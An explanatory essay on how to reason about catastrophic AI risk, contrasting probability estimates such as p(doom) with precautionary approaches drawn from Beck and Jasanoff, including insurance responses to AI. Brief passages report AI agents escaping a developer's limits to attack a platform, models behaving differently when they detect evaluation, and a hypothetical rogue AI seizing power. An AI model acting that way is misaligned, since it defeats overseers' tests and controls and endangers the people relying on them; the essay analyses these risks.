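# Precautionary humility and expected-value calculation as responses to catastrophic AI risk

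## Judging the danger of AI systems that do not yet exist

Precautionary humility and expected-value calculation are two ways of deciding what to do about a catastrophe that has never happened. Writers in both traditions now apply them to the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than today's could kill much or all of humanity. Those who calculate expected value assign this event a probability and compare possible actions by their average results. Advocates of precaution doubt that anyone can supply such a probability, and ask instead for protective measures, public deliberation and institutions that can correct their own mistakes. The disagreement predates concern about AI and has also arisen over climate change, biotechnology and fracking.

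### The dispute of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, then wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger also said the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

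A day later the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about the figure. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and left Google in 2023 with a warning about where the technology was going. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) reported that he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. In the same interview he said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Six weeks later Alpañés (2026) interviewed him for El País in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, and the headline gave his estimate of the chance that AI "will destroy us" as 1%. Headlines simplify, and this one gave no date for the destruction, so Hinton may not have changed his mind. Still, a tenfold gap between two remarks six weeks apart is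 hard to reconcile with an estimate based on data. Hinton has never claimed that his is, and in August he had told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

When the journalist Ezra Klein put Hinton's usual range of 10% to 20% to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science". He also said that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions*. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, relayed Hinton's answer that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious danger, and that nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison holds only in part, because bus companies keep crash records and there are no records of AI takeovers. A passenger who stays off the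 bus also loses only a few minutes, while people disagree widely about what the world would lose by holding AI back.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) criticized the practice of estimating the probability of AI catastrophe and questioned what a sensible estimate would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more honest by having forecasters name a measurable event and a deadline, then waiting to see who was right. This method is unsatisfactory for human extinction because nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Harford also doubted that a correct number would help much. He retold a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in instructions per second, but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. Their forecast could have been perfect and the company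 would still have missed laptops and game consoles. Similarly, an estimate of 10% doesn't show which safeguard would reduce the risk, though it may still affect how much effort people think safeguards deserve.

### What the numbers are numbers of

The estimates in this dispute describe different events. People in the field use p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, noted that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Scribner lists estimates of 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. News stories can also differ on what one person's estimate means. Fortune (2026)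 gave Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction within three decades, while Scribner gave it as the chance of societal collapse. By the reasoning of the European Food Safety Authority, which has to judge unfamiliar hazards, in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, nobody can quantify the uncertainty of an ill-defined question.

In forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is an event that kills about a tenth or more of the people alive, which today means more than 800 million. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. An AI system that took permanent control of everyone while killing relatively few people could be an existential catastrophe without reaching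 the death toll of a global one.

Some disagreements remain even when the events are clearly defined. Extinction is one way for a tenth of humanity to die, so its probability can never exceed the probability that at least a tenth die by the same date. Harford cites a project, with Tetlock among its members, whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone by about 2036 above 10%. No definition of "doom" makes those two estimates compatible, but an unstated condition might. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered current risks low and had in mind a future without proper safeguards. If so, his estimate assumes that we do too little, while the forecasters' estimate does not depend on that assumption.

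### Why the evidence is thin

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because none has occurred. Hinton made the point by saying that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. The lack of a catastrophe so far is not very reassuring, because the systems that might cause one have not yet been built. Smaller harms from AI do happen, and Harford thinks we might learn something from them about larger ones. How much we can learn depends on whether a catastrophe would happen in the same way as the smaller harms, which nobody knows.

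The systems in question have also not been built yet. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) drew on the work of more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member. In the report, published in February, they judged that the systems of the day could not cause humanity to lose control, but this finding covers only systems that already existed. The same experts believe that progress towards 2030 could slow, level off or speed up, according to the summary in CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Developers cannot even predict every ability that will emerge in the model they are training now, a point that One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* takes from the report. Within months of the report's publication, AI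 agents had escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack does not refute the February judgement, since a break-in is far less serious than a takeover, but it suggests that descriptions of current systems can quickly become outdated.

Tests of current AI models provide limited evidence about future systems, because the inference takes two steps and either can fail. The first is from a model's behaviour in a laboratory test to its behaviour in use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, so a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised that it was being tested. The second is from the current model to its successors, which may have abilities that no test of the current model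 could reveal. A bad result proves that a failure can happen, which makes it more informative than a good result showing only that the failure did not happen under the conditions tested.

Finally, people respond to warnings, and their response changes the outcome. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is *a* if the world adopts good safeguards and *b* if it does not, and that the chance of good safeguards is *q*. The overall probability is then

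p = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

With invented figures of 2% for *a*, 20% for *b* and 50% for *q*, the result is 11%. If announcing that figure causes enough alarm to raise the chance of good safeguards to 90%, the result falls to 3.8%, although the technology has not changed. If no catastrophe follows, sceptics will say that the forecaster was wrong and supporters will say that the warning worked, and the absence of a catastrophe will not settle which of them is right. The signatories of an open letter in October were trying to raise *q*. Constantin reported that Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about 400 others asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to keep a record of containment failures. Harford gives an older example of a prediction that affected its own outcome. Louis XI of France meant to execute his astrologer, but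 first asked the man to foretell his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and the king let him live.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

*Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* recounts that in 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which is uncertainty that people can measure, from uncertainty proper, which they cannot measure. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics during the Covid-19 pandemic, adds ignorance as a third category and sorts all three by what people know about the outcomes and their probabilities.

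Risk, in the narrow sense, is a danger whose possible outcomes and probabilities are known well enough to calculate with. Someone who buys one of 200 raffle tickets faces risk because the ticket will either win or lose, and its chance of winning is one in 200. Uncertainty means that people can list the outcomes but have no firm basis for the probabilities. Someone who introduces two friends can foresee that they may get on, quarrel or never speak again, but has no record of similar introductions from which to estimate the odds. Ignorance means that nobody has thought of some of the outcomes that matter. A family might pack for rain, cold and mosquitoes on a camping trip without considering that the campsite could have closed.

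AI catastrophe involves both uncertainty and ignorance. Anybody can list "everyone dies" as an outcome, but there is no basis for its probability. The routes to that outcome are not all known. Hinton named cyberattacks and the manipulation of people through talk, then said there were countless other ways. A safeguard against cyberattacks does nothing against a route that nobody has imagined. People also think of outcomes and fail to take them seriously. Hinton told the Guardian that a few years ago people dismissed rogue AI agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction.

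More research does not always turn ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk. According to *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, the science policy scholar Andy Stirling has argued that new knowledge often unsettles what people thought they knew. Everyday language blurs the distinctions between these terms, since "AI risk" usually means any danger from AI, calculable or not. The sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote about dangers that escape calculation, also used "risk" and "uncertainty" interchangeably.

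### Two ways to decide

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A traveller who faces a 1% chance of a £5,000 medical bill has an expected loss of £50, so full cover for £30 is a good buy on average. Existential-risk researchers, who study threats to humanity's survival, reason about AI in the same way, though the stakes are far larger and the probabilities have far less evidence behind them. They reply to critics of those probabilities that a decision has to rest on something. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* outlines a similar argument about the climate by the philosopher Dominic Roser. He argues that if poorly supported probabilities are the best available, people should use them, and the distinction between risk and uncertainty then makes no practical difference. Roser also thinks that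 people should follow their precautionary intuitions even when they have probabilities, so precaution and expected-value calculation are more compatible than their advocates sometimes suppose.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. *The Idea of Precaution*, an article on the ethics of biotechnology, distinguishes precaution from prevention, which deals with damage whose probability people can calculate. In the article's account, precaution can create a duty to act even when people know only that the probability of damage is above zero. Many harmless things meet that condition, so a workable rule needs further conditions. Other writers treat precaution less as a rule than as a way of deliberating. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes it as a habit of bringing starting assumptions into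 the open, including the one about who has to prove what.

That second reading is common in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology. Stirling's position on fracking, as *Framing ‘fracking’* presents it, is typical of the field. He holds that in new or fast-changing circumstances nobody can confidently reduce the uncertainties to single probabilities, so the decision should involve more kinds of people and compare more alternatives. Sheila Jasanoff, another STS scholar, calls the institutional habits that suit such cases "technologies of humility".

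Governments have to decide when to act. If they act early, they have little evidence and may burden a useful technology needlessly, but if they wait, they may not get the evidence until the harm occurs. So what should people do about AI systems that do not yet exist, who should do it, and on what grounds, when no probability estimate is well founded?

People who judge the danger by the same method can disagree about how much to worry. Someone who calculates expected value from Hubinger's 10% will want drastic measures, while someone who starts from a very small number may want few. People who distrust such numbers disagree just as sharply. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that the odds of extinction are "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing, but she still thinks it irresponsible not to talk about the danger. Huang also rejects the 10% figure,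 and he would like the predictions to stop.

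## Ulrich Beck on dangers that escape calculation

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck gave a general reason for distrusting estimates like Hubinger's 10% long before the debate over p(doom). He held that industrial societies had learned to live with accidents by counting them and paying for the damage, but that their most powerful technologies now create dangers for which neither method works. He first made the argument in a 1986 German book, published in English as *Risk Society* (1992), and developed it in essays during the 1990s and in a London lecture, *Living in the world risk society* (2006). *The Environmental Threat As Institutional Crisis*, a review of two of his other books, credited him with trying to grasp society as a whole when most social scientists were specialising. A drawback of this breadth is that Beck often uses one word for several different arguments.

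Beck describes a risk society as one that spends more and more of its effort debating, preventing and managing dangers it has produced itself. Where people are poor, they fight mainly over shares of wealth. As obvious need recedes, they also fight over who gets the pollution, and Beck thought West Germany had begun this change by the early 1970s. He knew that danger was not new, but the risks Columbus accepted were personal, and people could smell the filth in a medieval street. The senses cannot detect radioactivity, so people depend on experts and their instruments even to learn that they are in danger.

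### How societies learned to live with accidents

Beck calls the older way of handling danger the calculus of risk. It suits dangers such as a boiler explosion in a nineteenth-century cotton mill, which happens in one building and is soon over. Since there are many boilers, an insurer can count how many explode each year. If 20 out of 10,000 do, at an average cost of £5,000, the expected loss is £10 per boiler, and an insurer who charges £12 can expect to pay the claims and keep a surplus. The payouts compensate injured workers and widows, and an inspector can usually find out whether the owner neglected a valve.

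The arrangement also meant that nobody had to decide whether a particular death was morally acceptable, because the owner could keep running the boiler as long as he paid his premium and followed the rules. In the 2006 lecture, Beck said that accidents could occur because people considered them compensable.

### What breaks the calculation

Fallout from a reactor accident crosses borders, and some of the people it harms have not yet been born. In his essays of the 1990s, Beck described such an accident as an event with a beginning and no end, which means that nobody can ever finish adding up the damage. Slower harms also cross borders. Beck pointed out that Norway and Sweden had hardly any heavily polluting industry, yet emissions from other countries were killing their forests.

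Counting fails for several reasons, which Beck doesn't always keep apart. One is that severe reactor accidents are rare, so safety studies estimate the accidents that engineers can describe and leave the rest as "residual risk". Another is that people may not know a danger exists. The CFC coolants used in refrigerators had been known for some 45 years when the chemists Rowland and Molina suggested in 1974 that these gases destroy the ozone layer, a danger nobody could have inferred from records of refrigerator accidents.

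Even good measurements can mislead. A German council of environmental experts reported in 1985 that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck replied that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. He also objected to testing pollutants one at a time, because a dose that is harmless on its own may harm someone who eats, drinks and breathes in dozens of pollutants.

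Compensation fails when the damage is irreversible. Beck's examples include permanent changes to the climate and to human genes. The search for a culprit fails when the causes are spread across a whole economy. People blamed the dying forests, for example, on cars, power stations and foreign smokestacks in turn.

These conditions can fail separately. After a reactor accident, everybody knows whose reactor it was, but the damage may be too large to compensate. With pesticides, one person's illness may be limited enough to compensate, but often nobody can trace it to one factory. Beck's nuclear, chemical and genetic hazards therefore pose different problems. Stricter liability law might help where the culprit is known and able to pay, but not where the culprit can't be traced.

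### Who has to prove what, and to whom

The same council found DDT and two other toxic substances in mothers' milk, often in significant concentrations. The substances came from pesticides and herbicides that were already off the market, and the council could not determine how they had got into the milk. Beck imagines a woman in a Munich housing estate nursing her three-month-old son. She has no obvious party to sue. The manufacturer had a licence, and the authorities issued licences with the support of scientists. The farmer used the chemicals because European farm policy pushed him to produce as much as he could. All of them contributed to the harm, and each can blame another.

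Beck calls this organised irresponsibility. The division of labour is enough to spread the blame until nobody carries any of it, even without conspiracy or lawbreaking. He adds that calling the harm a "latent side effect" works as a kind of licence, because people can say they neither foresaw nor wanted it. Beck also complained that industrial societies give progress the benefit of the doubt, as courts do for an accused person.

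Beck calls the rules behind such cases "relations of definition". They settle who must prove that a product is dangerous, to whom, what counts as proof and who pays if the proof succeeds. The phrase is modelled on "relations of production", Marx's term for the arrangements by which factory owners hold power over others. Beck thought that control over the definition of danger also gives people power, because it lets them play down the dangers they impose on everyone else. Every interested party tries to define danger in a way that suits it, and warnings about the climate, for instance, make nuclear power look better.

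The lecture sets out two opposing rules for the burden of proof. Under laissez-faire, a thing is safe until somebody proves it dangerous, while under precaution, nothing is safe until somebody proves it harmless. For an AI system that nobody has built, either rule nearly decides the case in advance, because critics cannot prove that the system is dangerous and its developer cannot prove that it is harmless. A government that wants evidence to affect its decision has to ask for something between these two proofs.

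### Society as the laboratory

Beck argued in his 1990s essays that some technologies reverse the usual engineering order of testing a product before selling it. Someone has to build a full-size reactor to learn how it behaves over decades, and release a genetically altered organism to learn how it behaves in the wild. Society then becomes the laboratory, without anyone asking its members whether they want to take part. In 2006 he added that trial and error breaks down in these fields, because it is impossible to permit "just a small amount" of nuclear energy or genetically modified food.

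Beck's claim is too strong. Physicists run small research reactors, and biologists plant genetically modified crops in isolated fields before farmers get them. AI developers can similarly test a model after training it, then release it to a few customers before everyone else. But a small trial can't reveal a failure that appears only when millions of people use a system, or only when the system is capable enough to cause it. People also can't learn from an error unless some of them survive it. Beck's claim is therefore a weak objection to new technology in general, but a much stronger one to the few technologies whose worst failure would be final and would not appear in any trial.

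### Prevention in place of compensation

If no payment can make up for a loss, the remaining option is to prevent it. Beck takes this conclusion from the French scholar François Ewald, who argued that compensation was giving way to precaution. Prevention then extends to dangers nobody has proved to exist. Beck says people facing such dangers have to consider improbable scenarios as well as likely ones, and draw on imagination, suspicion and fear in addition to scientific experience.

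Beck warned that the line between reason and hysteria blurs when governments must act or hold back without knowing whether a danger is real. His example was the Iraq War of 2003, which the United States and its allies fought at least partly to keep terrorists from obtaining weapons of mass destruction, though they could not know whether terrorists would obtain them. Staying out would also have rested on ignorance, he said, because terrorists might have obtained the weapons while everyone else waited for proof. Politicians make the problem worse, since they suffer more for missing a catastrophe than for overreacting to one.

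*Risk Society* contains a blunter argument for prevention. However low the probability of an accident, Beck wrote, it is too high when a single accident means annihilation. Taken literally, this has the same flaw as a duty to act on any probability above zero, and it can rule out both of two options. Building a powerful AI system might end in annihilation, but so might refusing to build one, if it would have helped stop an engineered pandemic. Beck doesn't say how to tell serious possibilities from far-fetched ones, though others have tried to in formal precautionary rules.

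### Is a refusal to insure a good test?

Beck looked to the insurance market for a sign that a danger had escaped calculation, so that he did not have to trust either engineers or protesters. He thought that when engineers promise a plant is safe but private insurers refuse to cover it, the insurers' refusal is more telling, because they have their own money at stake. *Risk Society* states that atomic plants "are not privately insured or insurable".

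This is factually wrong. Since 1957, the US Price-Anderson Act has combined private insurance for reactor operators with a second layer of funding, first from the government and later from the nuclear industry. The Act also caps operators' liability.

Terrorism makes a better test case, because insurers had to decide quickly and in public. Bougen (2009), in *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society*, followed the debates in the US Congress after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers faced claims of around $40 billion on terrorism cover that they had routinely included at no charge. Fifteen days after the attacks, an industry representative told Congress that such cover would become impossible to provide. A month later another witness, the director of aviation at New Orleans airport, described the offers he had received. Before the attacks the airport paid $321,000 a year for $300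 million of cover against essentially all risks, including war and terrorism. Soon after 20 September he could get only a policy that excluded both. He then received an offer of $50 million of terrorism cover for $450,000, followed by a rival offer of the same cover for just over $300,000. In the week of the hearing he was offered another $100 million for $573,000.

Taking both of the last two offers would have cost the airport about $873,000 for $150 million of cover, or $5.82 per $1,000. It had previously paid $1.07 per $1,000 for a policy that covered much more than terrorism. The price per $1,000 had risen more than fivefold and the cover had halved, but insurers were selling again within weeks, before the government had put in any money. They still did not know the probability of an attack, and in 2005 an industry witness described much of the work as "guesswork". Some members of Congress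 suspected that the industry had exaggerated its helplessness to obtain public money, and Bougen shows that terrorism cover later became a lucrative business.

Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, also found that the evidence contradicted many of Beck's claims about insurability. But they found that insurers' guesses about uncertain losses and hopes of windfall profits can lead them to withdraw cover suddenly, leaving some customers with none.

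Beck's best defence is that these policies insure only part of the danger. A policy capped at $150 million covers only the first $150 million of damage, however much an attack destroys. The Cato Institute (2005) described the US terrorism scheme of 2002 as providing up to $100 billion of cover, with losses shared between insurers and the federal government. Congress meant the scheme to last three years, then extended it in 2005 and again in 2007. Beck had conceded in 2002 that private insurers would keep a role, and that businesses, insurers and states would have to negotiate who pays for what. On this reading, his test is whether private insurers will cover the whole of the worst loss alone, and they will not do so for reactors or terrorism.

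The defence works, but it shifts the argument from probability to money. An insurer who knew the exact probability of a $10 trillion disaster still could not pay for it, and insurers sold terrorism cover while knowing very little about the probability of an attack. Whether insurers will cover a danger is therefore poor evidence of whether its probability can be, or has been, calculated. Insurability works better as a metaphor than as a measurement, and a reviewer quoted by the publisher of *World Risk Society*, Beck's 1999 essay collection, remarked that it runs through the book "in an almost metaphorical sense".

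### What insurers have done about AI

Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as libel. Much of the US insurance industry uses standard wording from Verisk, which prepared new forms for January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from this cover. The forms define generative AI broadly enough to include any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By February, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit claims arising from chatbots and other AI systems, S&P Global reported. In July, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes told Carrier Management (2026) that more and more insurers were filing to use the Verisk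 forms.

This looks like the retreat Beck would have predicted, but the details fit his account less well. Insurers can choose whether to use the Verisk exclusion, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) pointed out that cyber or property policies might still pay for some AI losses, such as the failure of a logistics platform that disrupts a supply chain. Most insurers have not taken a position. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that their policies do not mention AI, which leaves customers and insurers to argue about coverage after a loss.

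In September the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named four kinds of AI loss: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider. The journalist Martin Hinton noted in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) that the two firms did not say which policy would pay for each. All four are ordinary commercial losses that businesses will keep suffering, so insurers will eventually have enough claims to set prices. For now, insurers lack clear contracts and a record of past losses, as they did for terrorism in October 2001.

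Some people in the insurance industry already want to reverse its retreat from AI. Testudo, a start-up, plans to sell AI cover. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to help build an American market for AI insurance. If a market grows, the exclusions of 2026 will look like an early stage in pricing a new product.

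The document that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, further supports Beck. In it, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. The company also warned that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning therefore covers both the size of the loss, which insurers may not have enough money to pay, and the difficulty of calculating the danger. The cyber chief at the insurer Liberty called it "a signal", according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*.

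The signal is hard to interpret, however. Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly because investors can sue over an omission. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that the filing also disclosed that Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a known sum in a finished dispute. Insurers leave losses unpaid for many reasons, most of them unrelated to global catastrophe.

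The insurers' behaviour supports Beck on the modest point that private cover shrinks where past losses are no guide to future ones. It doesn't show that this limit is permanent. It also isn't evidence about extinction, since nobody buys insurance against an event that would leave no one to pay or receive a claim.

### Three claims inside "incalculable"

Beck tends to treat three claims as one: that the probability is unknown, that no payment could compensate for the loss, and that experts lack the authority to decide. Any of them can be true without the others. A publisher doesn't know the chance that a first novel will flop, but can easily bear the loss if it does. A surgeon may know from long records that one patient in 1,000 dies during an operation, but no payment can compensate for that death. Engineers may know exactly how much land a new dam will flood and what the houses there are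 worth, but still have no right to decide by themselves to flood the village.

We don't know the probability of a catastrophe from unbuilt AI systems, but this alone doesn't tell us whether the danger is large or small. Nobody can calculate the chance that the publisher's novel will start a war either, and nobody worries about it. Showing that an incalculable danger is serious requires other evidence, such as a plausible account of how the disaster would happen or a smaller failure of the same kind. Those who dismiss the danger need evidence too, since not knowing the probability supports a low estimate no more than a high one.

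No payment could compensate for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over society, but a company can compensate the victim of a deepfake fraud, and courts already know how to order it to. Beck's case for putting prevention first therefore applies much more to the worst outcomes than to the everyday harms that insurers are now excluding. It also does not settle how much prevention is worthwhile, because every safeguard uses money and effort that could go towards preventing some other irreversible loss.

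The claim about authority is the most durable of the three, because it would hold even if forecasts were perfect. Suppose somebody could prove that a planned AI system had exactly a 1% chance of killing everyone. People would still have to decide whether its benefits justified that chance, and the proof would not settle who should decide. Beck wrote that "there is no expert on risk", and he was right if he meant that no technical training qualifies a person to say how much danger other people should accept.

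Beck sometimes went further and belittled the technical work, for example by objecting that an accident can never strictly refute a forecast of safety. One accident can't, but if engineers predict one meltdown in 10,000 years and three happen in a decade, nobody should go on believing them. Campbell and Currie defended risk analysis in *Against Beck*, and on this point it deserves defending. Beck admitted that public protest is blind without scientific argument, so protesting citizens need experts of their own. He said much less about how a government should bring public protest and scientific argument together, a problem that Jasanoff, who drew on his work, made central to hers.

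## Jasanoff's technologies of humility and the kinds of not knowing

Beck left open how a government should bring public protest and scientific argument together. Sheila Jasanoff, an environmental lawyer by training who teaches science and technology studies at Harvard, took up the problem in *Technologies of Humility* (2003), which draws on his work. She argued that governments have put great effort into predicting what new technologies will do and very little into examining what they cannot predict.

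Jasanoff uses "technology" to mean a method or, better still, a habit of thought that an institution has made routine. A hospital has a technology of humility if its staff meet after every unexpected death to ask what they missed. Her technologies of hubris are risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis, climate modelling and other predictive methods that governments use to manage technology even where much is uncertain.

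Jasanoff writes that the new methods should "complement the predictive approaches", although the word "hubris" makes it sound as though she wants to abolish them. She credits the older social sciences with making poverty, unemployment and illness visible, often as a step towards managing them. A government that took her advice would keep paying for risk assessments, but it would also ask people other than the assessors what each one had left out.

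Jasanoff rejects the belief that experts can establish the facts free of politics and then hand them to politicians. American advisory committees on air pollution, for example, have to decide who counts as the "maximally exposed person". It might be someone who lives beside the factory fence for 70 years, or a child who plays there every afternoon. Measurement cannot settle this, yet the choice affects how much pollution the factory may emit.

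### What predictive methods miss

Jasanoff thinks predictive methods draw attention towards what analysts already know. Clear short-term dangers get more attention than vague long-term ones, and skilful analysis looks more complete than it is. Brian Wynne, a British STS scholar, gives the ozone hole as an example in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (2019). He recounts that NASA at first denied the hole when other scientists reported it in 1985. NASA's own satellites had been collecting ozone data automatically, but its programmers had set the software to treat such large changes as false readings. More precise instruments would not have helped, because the mistake was in the programmers' assumption about what the instruments could find.

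Jasanoff also objects that expert frameworks shut people out of political argument. A farmer may oppose a genetically modified seed because it would tie him to one supplier, but he can't say so on a form that covers only health and wildlife. Similarly, a consultation that collected only citizens' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe would leave out the objection that a private company has no right to impose even a small risk of one. Experts decide what belongs in the analysis, and their claim to be objective makes that decision hard to notice, let alone dispute.

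Institutions tend to keep a faulty assumption even after events expose it. Toxicologists have steadily refined their tests, but the tests still assume that people are exposed to one chemical at a time, which Beck also complained about. Analysts have tended to leave out combined exposures as too messy. Jasanoff's other example is the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where an American-designed chemical factory released methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. The international chemical industry responded by improving its internal accounting and how it communicated risks, but nobody developed a method for assessing what happens when a company moves a dangerous process from one industrial culture to a very different one.

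These examples show that predictive methods can have serious blind spots. They don't show how common such blind spots are, because Jasanoff chose failures and did not compare them with assessments that worked. Some could also be fixed without giving up prediction, since toxicologists could test mixtures and NASA could rewrite its software. Her claim is that people in institutions rarely question an assumption their whole routine depends on unless an outsider makes them. AI developers would repeat the toxicologists' mistake if they tested each model alone before releasing it to interact with many others.

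### Four questions for a system that nobody has built

Jasanoff sorts the missing questions under four headings. People should ask what a technology is for (framing), who will be hurt (vulnerability), who benefits (distribution) and how anyone can know (learning). She had chemicals, seeds and stem cells in mind, so the questions need some adapting for AI. Suppose a company is planning an AI system that would do AI research with little human supervision and help design its own successors.

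Framing is how people state a problem before they try to solve it. Someone who believes that violence is genetic may never look for social causes that a government could change. Jasanoff observes that few governments have a systematic way of revising the first statement of a problem. She thinks that involving members of the public, who have less invested in that statement, should improve it and add to the list of options. A related idea of hers is that shared pictures of the future shape what societies do. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) applies this idea to the stories people tell about AI risk. It concludes that these stories contain hidden assumptions and could narrow the choice of policies if they enter policy-making.

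For the research system, people could ask:

- What would the company achieve with it that human researchers with weaker tools could not achieve more slowly?
- Will the safety tests cover one copy of the system, or the thousands of copies that the company means to run together?
- Does the list of options include not building it?

On vulnerability, Jasanoff complains that risk analysts treat people as passive objects in the path of a disaster. They sort people into groups, such as children or the genetically predisposed, and overlook history, place and social ties, which can determine who recovers. If two towns lost electronic payments on the same day, for instance, the one where shopkeepers know their customers well enough to give credit would cope better. Analysts should therefore ask the people who would live through the failure, because they can describe where they are weak and what would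 help them hold out, which a national average cannot show.

The company could ask hospital managers and power engineers how long they could work by hand if a rogue system disabled their computers. It could also ask which weaknesses their staff know about but have never reported, and who would be left without help.

Jasanoff's focus on vulnerability is much less useful for the most extreme disasters. She notes that the collapse of the World Trade Center killed executives and janitors alike, and differences in vulnerability would matter even less if everyone died. They still matter for smaller disasters, and they may also matter for preventing the largest one, since an AI system trying to seize power would probably attack the most vulnerable targets first.

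Distribution is about who gains and who loses from a technology. Jasanoff says official attempts to study this have largely failed. European governments briefly considered making the social and economic effects of biotechnology a "fourth hurdle" for new products, then dropped the idea. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which arguably had a duty to study such effects, closed in 1995. Ethics committees often come in at the end of the process and reassure the public that moral questions have been considered. Jasanoff would prefer citizens, experts and officials to talk regularly from the earliest stage of research, so that they can identify who would gain and lose while a company can still change its plans.

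For the research system, this means asking who would own its discoveries, who would share the danger but not the profits, and whether anyone has consulted those people. Distribution matters even when the risk is human extinction. A shareholder and a subsistence farmer would face the same chance of death, but only the shareholder stands to become rich if all goes well. A calculation that adds up everyone's gains and losses can hide this difference.

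Learning, one of the four, is harder than its wide support suggests. Jasanoff argues that the cause of a failure is seldom obvious. Those in power may see one cause and people at the margins another, and an institution notices only what its own practices allow it to notice. She advises against hunting for a single cause and wants public settings in which people compare several explanations. This produces a set of rival accounts with their strengths and weaknesses, which is less satisfying than a verdict but harder for one party to control.

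Before the company builds its system, it could say what test result would make it cancel the project. It could also decide who outside the company may read the system's records after a failure, and where an employee who disputes the official explanation can publish another one. The company has to make these arrangements in advance and draw on small failures, because nobody will hold an inquiry after the largest one.

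### When participation comes too late or makes things worse

All four headings rely on asking people, and Jasanoff acknowledges that this can go badly. Citizens may lack the knowledge or the money to use the procedures open to them. They may be heard only after officials have chosen an option, or attend a one-off conference that is forgotten a year later. Even when citizens are consulted in time, openness can turn a disagreement into a fight in which each side picks apart the other's claims.

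Her example is a 1998 law that gave the public access to data from publicly funded research. Senator Richard Shelby attached it to a spending bill at the last minute. He wanted to force Harvard researchers to release data from a study of fine particles in the air, which the US Environmental Protection Agency had used to justify a strict pollution limit. Greater transparency is usually good, but Shelby wanted to use it to attack the limit. The opposite danger is that officials let the public speak only in the language of risk assessment, so radical objections never come up.

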